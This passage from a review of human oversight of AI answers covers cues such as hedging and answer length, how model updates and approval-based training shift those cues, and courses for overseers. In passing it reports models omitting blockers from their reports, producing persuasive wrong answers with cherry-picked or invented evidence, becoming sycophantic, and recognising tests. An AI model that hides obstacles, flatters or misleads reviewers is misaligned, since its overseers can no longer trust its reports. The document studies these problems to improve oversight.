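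The study is more informative about another habit, asking a model "Are you sure?" and treating a change of answer as a sign that the first one was wrong. On ordinary problems, GPT-4o was right about 970 times in 1,000. When the researchers questioned its answers, it abandoned only 5 to 8 of those right answers and about 8 of the 30 wrong ones, so at least half of the answers it changed had been wrong. The DeepSeek model was right about 950 times in 1,000, but "Are you sure?" led it to abandon more than 400 right answers. Even if it also changed all 50 of its wrong answers, fewer than 11% of the changed answers would have been wrong to begin with. (An appendix gives the model's accuracy after questioning as 37%, lower than these figures imply, which would make its changes of mind even less useful.)

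An overseer who learned this cue on GPT-4o would reject many good answers from DeepSeek. Both models are now old, but newer ones may well differ just as much.

### From one version to the next

Cues can also shift between versions from the same developer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, its November 2026 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Little else about the models' conduct would have alerted a user. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), according to the system card as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

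The cue here is that a report mentions no trouble, and an overseer would find it hard to notice this cue becoming less reliable. As an invented example, suppose obstacles block 10 of every 100 tasks, and the old model reports 8 of those obstacles while the new one reports 6. The overseer receives 92 reports that mention no trouble from the old model, 2 of them misleading, and 94 from the new model, 4 of them misleading. The chance that such a report hides a blocked task has roughly doubled, while the reports as a whole look almost the same.

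OpenAI adds that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The same model can therefore omit less in one product than in another, and changing the instructions could alter a cue even if the model stays the same.

The link between an answer's length and its accuracy can also change. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which users knew by the same name. When asked to reason step by step about whether a number was prime, the March version usually wrote out its working, while the June version tended to give only a yes or no. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A user who had learned to trust GPT-4's short answers most would have been badly misled by the June version.

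### When a better model makes a worse team

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how AI updates affect users. In their experiment, crowd workers saw a series of objects, each with a recommendation from a simulated AI. They could accept the recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and accepting a wrong one cost them more than accepting a right one earned. They learned from the outcomes which kinds of object the AI got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate version.

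The workers did better if the new version made mistakes only where the old one had. If it made mistakes on objects the old version had handled well, they did worse, even though the new version was more accurate, because they kept accepting recommendations that had become unreliable.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. For example, an old model might answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one 850. If the new model keeps all 800 right answers, compatibility is 1, and its 150 errors are all on questions where users already knew to be careful. If it keeps only 680 and gains 170 elsewhere, compatibility is 0.85, and 120 of its 150 errors are on questions where users had good reason to trust the old model.

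Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = L + λ · D

L is the new model's ordinary loss, a measure of its errors. D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those examples matter. Using data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, Bansal and colleagues found that they could often make the new model considerably more compatible with the old one while giving up little accuracy.

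Later researchers counted the answers that an update turns from right to wrong, which they call negative flips. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues found negative flips in image classifiers, and Yuqing Xie and colleagues found them in language classifiers, even when overall accuracy had risen. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple reported in 2024 that a small add-on trained to reduce negative flips could cut them by up to 40% between versions of a language model. These studies show that the conditions for Bansal's effect are common, but they don't show how much harm it does, because they measured models and not their users.

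Bansal's workers had learned which kinds of object the AI failed on, which is closer to knowing a system's weak topics than to reading a cue in its answers. Compatibility would not protect a cue such as hedging, because a new model could get right everything the old model got right and still stop hedging when it is wrong.

### How training on approval weakens a cue

Tuning a model on human ratings can make a valid cue less useful. Suppose a model gives specific evidence in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Raters who cannot check everything reasonably prefer answers with evidence. The model can then get higher ratings by being right more often or by giving evidence more often, and giving evidence is usually easier. If training raises the two shares to 95% and 90%, the AUROC for predicting error from missing evidence falls from 0.65 to about 0.53. Missing evidence still suggests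 an error, but too few answers lack evidence for the cue to catch many errors.

Answer length seems to have changed as a cue in a similar way. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the improvement in the scores of models trained on human preferences came from writing longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of that improvement.

Training on human ratings can also discourage hedging. Tom Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the preference data used to train models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A model trained on such data would probably drop hedges from wrong answers as readily as from right ones.

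In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured how training models on human feedback affects raters' judgments. They had people judge computer programs and answers to questions about long passages, produced by models before and after this training. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by around 20 percentage points on both tasks.

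The wrong answers had become harder to catch, even for someone who did more than glance at them. On the passages, the trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. The raters had only minutes for each item and the models were small by today's standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Developers also now train heavily on tasks where software can check the answer, which leaves less room for this kind of persuasion on those tasks.

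Users' approval can still change a widely used model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In that version, the model's agreement with an idea was even weaker evidence than before that the idea was good.

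### How training can make hedges more useful

Checking answers by software does not by itself produce honest hedges. If a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", it never loses by guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

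p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini declined 1% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 52%. They were right on similar shares of the questions (24% and 22%), but o4-mini was wrong on 75% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%. When they did answer, o4-mini was wrong about 76% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%, so an answer from the newer model was more likely to be correct.

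Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to state its confidence as a number. The reward was

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². Honesty about confidence is therefore the best policy, and so is choosing the answer most likely to be right.

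This reward also discourages a model from giving the same confidence every time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Stating 60% for every question would match its overall accuracy but incur an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for stating 90% and 30% where they apply. Damani and colleagues found that, on questions that require combining several facts, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after training with this reward and 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness, while accuracy was almost the same.

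People can benefit from such training too. In 2024 Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models so that a simulated listener would accept their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Human readers then accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. Like Wen's models, these learned from how a listener reacted, but their reward also depended on whether the answer was correct.

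An overseer whose old model hedged at random would have learned to ignore hedges. If a new model were trained to hedge when it is more likely to be wrong, the overseer would benefit little from its hedges until they started paying attention to them again.

### Testing a cue again

A learned cue needs to be retested each time the model changes, and one overseer can seldom do this alone. Suppose 70% of the old model's wrong answers contained a warning of a problem and 42% of the new model's do, roughly the two ends of the range that Lachenmaier and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a drop with a standard test at the 5% level, the overseer needs about 48 wrong answers from each version. If 5% of answers are wrong, finding that many means checking about 960 randomly chosen answers per version. The overseer would also have to check right answers for warnings,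 because a change in false alarms matters too.

An organisation can do this faster by asking both versions the same questions, with known answers. If the models get 40% of the questions wrong, about 120 answers would supply 48 errors. The test should resemble ordinary work, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Using questions from the organisation's past work would reduce this risk.

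Overseers first have to know that the model has changed. Lachenmaier and her co-authors think users are unlikely to know enough about how each model behaves to predict its responses. Some products choose the model for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, software decided whether a faster model or a slower reasoning model would answer each message. OpenAI published the omissions it found in GPT-6.2, but in release documents that many people who read the models' reports will never open. It did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

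## What training helps?

Overseers who learn only from their own work get little feedback, and part of what they have learned can stop being true with each new model. An organisation could train them instead. Researchers have tried describing the AI's typical errors to people, letting them practise with an AI that fails, warning them, and teaching them how to check an answer.

A course can lead overseers to catch more errors without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 errors, and two overseers each initially reject 8 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. After training, both reject 14 of the wrong answers, so they would get the same score if only caught errors counted. But the first now also rejects 28 right answers, while the second still rejects only 8. The first overseer's d′ has fallen from about 1.0 to 0.9, so the course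 has only made that person more suspicious. The second overseer's d′ has risen to 1.8.

### Telling people where the AI goes wrong

Early courses taught people which questions to leave to an AI. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), 50 crowdworkers answered questions about short Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer instead. The researchers made it always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

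The training consisted of nine examples. For each one, trainees answered the question or handed it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also looked at two related questions and a list of typical words, and wrote themselves a rule for when to trust the AI. They then got 15 new questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on eight of them.

Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote accurate rules. Trainees averaged 58.2 on a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, and an untrained group averaged 57.6. The comparison put the trainees at a disadvantage, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

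Trainees' scores on the questions they handed over to the AI are a better measure of what they had learned. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so handing over questions at random would give a score of about 47% on those. The trainees scored 50.7%, and even those with accurate rules scored only 53.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own rules. In lens model terms, the trainees with accurate rules knew roughly the right weights but applied them inconsistently.

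Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave trainees ready-made rules. An algorithm grouped cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model wrote a rule describing each group. Trainees judged an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and how often the AI and people succeeded on such cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

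One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time, untrained people working with it 77.2%, and trained people working with it 82.6%. The trained group also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5% for the untrained group. Since trained people relied on the AI more and still did better than either people or the AI alone, they had probably become better at choosing when to use it.

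It is less clear that the written rules were responsible. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without the rules, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no training, but the gap between 80.4% and 82.6% could also be due to chance.

The same method did not improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, which was 74.4% with training and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations had already helped people, partly because some explanations were statements that the model could not answer. If so, the untrained group was already using a valid surface cue, and the training had less to add.

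Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why those lessons had failed. They first asked which error patterns are worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit it

Coverage is the same as the hit rate. Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, so that at least one in three answers that fit it is wrong. They applied this threshold to school topics and academic subjects, but it also works for surface cues. In the invented table of 100 answers, hedges have a coverage of 12/20 = 0.60 and an error ratio of 12/20 = 0.60, so they would just qualify. With the weaker hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured and an error rate of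 5%, the error ratio is only about 0.12.

Better models have fewer such patterns to teach. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five teachable topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. The automatic methods for finding patterns were also unreliable. The method used for the failed lessons produced descriptions that scored, at best, an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale for how well they matched the known patterns, so those trainees may have learned some poor rules.

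Stringham and colleagues then repeated the question-answering lessons with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

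This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the questions were the same both times and there was no untrained group. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Similarly, an overseer who has learned to distrust long answers could wrongly distrust one when the question requires it.

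Trainees have less to remember if the screen shows the AI's record for each case. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged from census details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Everyone did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, with feedback after each. One group had no AI. The other groups saw suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and some also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people.

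| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. The group shown the AI's record on similar people along with its suggestion did 2.5 points better than the group shown only the suggestion, but this difference could be due to chance.

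The researchers paired half of the AI's errors with a low figure for similar people and half with a misleadingly high one. Their regressions imply that, for a typical participant, the low figures cut acceptance of wrong suggestions from about 62% to 48%, while the high ones raised it from about 84% to 91%. Acceptance of right suggestions rose from about 93% to 97%. People therefore used the information, but it helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones only as far as it was informative. The same would probably be true of a list of cue validities.

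All these courses taught people about kinds of cases, such as topics or types of photograph, so they provide only indirect evidence about surface cues.

### Practising with an AI that fails

Much of the research on practice with failures comes from simulated control rooms. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people supervise a process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. During training, one group saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that it could be wrong.

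People who had practised with failures later looked up more of the readings they needed. Those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least, but many people who checked too little were never misled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice with failures makes people check more fully, but much weaker evidence that it makes them accept fewer wrong diagnoses. With two groups of 12, even a drop from six people misled to three could easily be due to chance.

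A follow-up study, also with 24 participants, suggests that people learn about the particular kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some trainees experience faults that the aid failed to announce. These trainees later monitored the alarms more closely and missed fewer unannounced faults, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and followed wrong ones just as often.

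For AI answers, this suggests practising with the errors that matter most at work. A trainee who has seen only invented references may learn to check that links work. That will not help much when the page exists but does not support the claim.

People can also check more fully and still accept a wrong answer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it did. They also distinguished three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some people leave part of the evidence unchecked. Others see that the evidence contradicts the aid but discount it, or look straight at it without taking it in. Practice in opening more sources addresses only the first problem. To address the other two, trainees would have to explain what is in a source before deciding whether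 it supports the answer.

Practice can also counteract the effect of rare errors. In the earlier searches for rare targets, people who seldom found one became reluctant to report any. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and every response received feedback. Afterwards, people remained more willing to report a target through long stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback. The practice improved their criterion for reporting a target but did not make them better at seeing one.

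An organisation could try the same with AI answers by giving overseers a short set with many known errors before a shift. Whether it would work with text is unknown. It could also do harm if overseers came to believe that the system was wrong half the time.

### Warnings and short courses

Warnings are the easiest kind of training to give, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all within the same narrow range of colour balance. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

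In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
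|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments look promising. People who read a warning about errors made about half as many mistakes on samples with those errors, and they did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right. This suggests they had become better at telling when the AI was wrong, rather than just more suspicious. However, the evidence was on the screen next to the AI's label, so a warning could help a great deal just by prompting people to look. An overseer checking a long report on an unfamiliar subject has much more to do after deciding to be careful.

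In the third experiment, the same general warning barely reduced mistakes while the AI was on, and people with the AI made about eight times as many mistakes as people without it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did protect people after the AI was turned off. At that stage, the unwarned group's mistakes differed significantly from those of people who had never had the AI, and the warned group's did not. But the evidence for their conclusion is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

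They also advise stressing an AI's errors over its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who read "80% correct", but that difference could also be due to chance.

Ignorance of the error rate was not the main problem either. In the first experiment, students given no accuracy information followed more of the bad advice than the other two groups did, even though they afterwards gave the closest estimate of how many recommendations had been wrong (22%, against a true 17%).

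More specific instruction may do better. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation, published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000, in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. They followed fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer unannounced events. Bahner's trainees, who practised with missed alarms, showed the opposite pattern, so the two methods might complement each other. Skitka's result also counts against Parasuraman and Manzey's view, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training cannot prevent the bias.

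AI literacy courses are meant to teach more than caution. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how systems work and fail, and giving them plain summaries of expected performance, since few users know what a benchmark score of 85% means for them. These ideas are reasonable, but people can understand how a language model works without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

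In a 2025 trial, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned high-school students either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations. Like the first overseer's training in the opening example, it lowered trust without helping students tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

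Training in how to use AI can also raise reliance on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists an experiment that gave people prompt-engineering training before a task beyond the AI's abilities. In what appears to be the same experiment, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would mislead them. About 84% of those without AI solved it, as did about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to prompting. The introduction taught people to get more out of GPT-4, which may have made its wrong answer more convincing.

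Longer courses may not be enough either. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were still susceptible to ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of AI training.

### Teaching people to check

Schools and universities have faced a similar problem with websites. Many taught students to use a checklist of questions, such as the CRAAP test, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students can answer several of these questions from surface cues on the page itself, such as a recent date, a named author or a professional design. Anyone who wants a website to look reliable can add these cues.

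In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it. Both had professional-looking sites. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers had quickly opened new tabs to see what others said about each organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

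Students can learn to check online sources fairly quickly. In a 2022 field study, Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons with about 500 high-school students. Trainees practised leaving a page, choosing among search results and finding out who was behind a claim. They improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes did. But tests of this kind often use mostly doubtful sources, so a student who had only become more suspicious might also do well on them.

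Folco Panizza and colleagues dealt with that problem by including both valid and invalid scientific content. In two online experiments with 5,387 people, published in 2022, a pop-up advised some participants to consult other sites and look beyond the first search results. Those who saw it did these things more often, but it improved their accuracy only when they did not already know the source. Paying people for correct judgements improved accuracy more generally, and combining payment with the pop-up worked better than either alone.

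Lateral reading must be adapted for AI answers, because a chatbot's answer has no single author whose reputation would show whether to trust it, and the same system writes both good and bad answers. An overseer would have to pick out the most important claim and look for it in an independent source. This could plausibly work, but the studies of lateral reading did not test it.

Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. This fits Yazan and colleagues' earlier finding that ordinary web searches did not predict better judgements of a chatbot's answers. A course would therefore have to teach people where to look and what counts as support, not just encourage them to search.

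The tools that come with an answer also make a difference. In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three such tools with 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had edited the wrong ones to match the correct ones in format and specificity, so surface cues were of little use.

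One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The last two columns below follow from the reported averages and the 30% share of wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
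| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time with no significant loss of accuracy. The AI explanations saved even more time, also with no significant loss of overall accuracy, but people caught far fewer errors.

This doesn't show in overall accuracy because people with AI explanations also rejected very few right answers. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. The tools therefore differed greatly in how readily people accepted an answer, but only slightly in how well they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

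The best choice depends on the error rate and on how much harm a mistake does. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, those with the whole article would miss about 13 errors and reject about 86 right answers. Those with paragraphs would miss about 10 errors and reject about 151 right answers, and those with AI explanations would miss about 30 and reject about 18.

The experiment may underestimate how useful AI explanations are in some real products. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told that model to justify the answer it received. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. A model asked to look for errors, or to argue both sides, might have done better.

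People with the whole text of an article were the most accurate on details that drew on several parts of it, although their lead over people with paragraphs could be due to chance. An overseer could reasonably start with the paragraphs and open the full source when an answer combines several facts.

People given better evidence may not act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer into claims and marks which ones the source papers support. In a test with 26 researchers, the tool lowered their trust in the AI compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the AI's text no more than before. Participants found the display cluttered and were short of time. Training overseers to check AI output may also fail to change what they do unless they get time to check.

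### A worked training session

A training session on surface cues can combine these findings. One example is an insurance company whose staff approve AI answers to customers' questions about their policies. All the figures here are invented.

The company first draws 500 answers at random from the past month, instead of collecting known mistakes, and specialists mark each one right or wrong. The company uses 300 to measure cues, 100 for practice and 100 for a test. Each set has an error rate of 20%.

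Trainees begin by guessing which features go with errors. They then see what the 300 answers showed.

| Feature of the answer | Wrong when present | Wrong when absent | What trainees learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 36 of 96 (38%) | 24 of 204 (12%) | Makes an error more likely, so check these first |
| Longer than usual for this kind of question | 30 of 102 (29%) | 30 of 198 (15%) | Makes an error more likely, so check these next |
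| At least one citation | 54 of 274 (20%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | Tells you almost nothing |

The sheet gives counts and states the direction of each cue in words, because laboratory studies found that people often have trouble working out the direction. Before using the sheet, the company should check that the differences hold within each type of policy, to avoid the problem in the earlier tax law example.

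Trainees then practice on 58 answers. The first 28 include 14 errors, so that trainees see plenty of them. The next 30 include 6, the usual share, and the trainer tells everyone about the change. For each answer, trainees decide from its surface cues whether to check it. If they do, they read the relevant paragraphs of the policy, say in their own words what these establish, and accept or reject the answer. They learn whether every answer was right, including those they didn't check. When a short, unhedged answer turns out to be wrong, the trainer points out that leaving it unchecked was still reasonable given the cues.

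The test uses the remaining 100 answers, which include 20 errors, and trainees get no feedback. It has two parts because choosing what to check and checking it well are different skills. In the first part, trainees see only the answers and pick 32 to check. Random picks would include about 6 errors and seldom more than 10, while picking the hedged answers would include about 12 if hedges predict errors as well as they did in the audit. In the second part, trainees judge all 100 answers with access to the policy documents, and the company calculates d′ and c from how many wrong and right answers they reject.

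The company would test the session by randomly assigning some staff to it and giving the others a short warning and the same amount of time with ordinary answers. Both groups would take the same test immediately afterward and a different one a month later. If the trained staff reject more answers than the other group, and the increase is the same for right and wrong answers, the session has mainly made them suspicious.

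Most parts of this session have some support, but often from other tasks.

| Part of the session | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Showing measured cue validities | Yes, in laboratory tasks, where it seems to help more than outcomes alone. Using it for the wording of AI answers is inference. |
| Practice with immediate outcomes | Yes, with an AI's numerical confidence scores. Using it for several text cues at once is inference. |
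| Many errors early in practice | Yes, in visual search. Using it for AI answers is inference. |
| Reading retrieved paragraphs | Yes, with AI answers, as a tool without training. |
| Saying what the source establishes | Inference from the ways people overlook contradictory evidence. |
| Separate tests of choosing and checking | Inference. The measures themselves are standard. |
| The whole session | No. |

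Even a trainee who applied the cue sheet perfectly would miss some errors. In the audit, 24 of the 60 wrong answers had no hedge, and some of those would also be short. Trained staff should also check a few random unflagged answers each week. This catches some of the remaining errors, and the results add to the audit, which the company has to repeat whenever the model changes.
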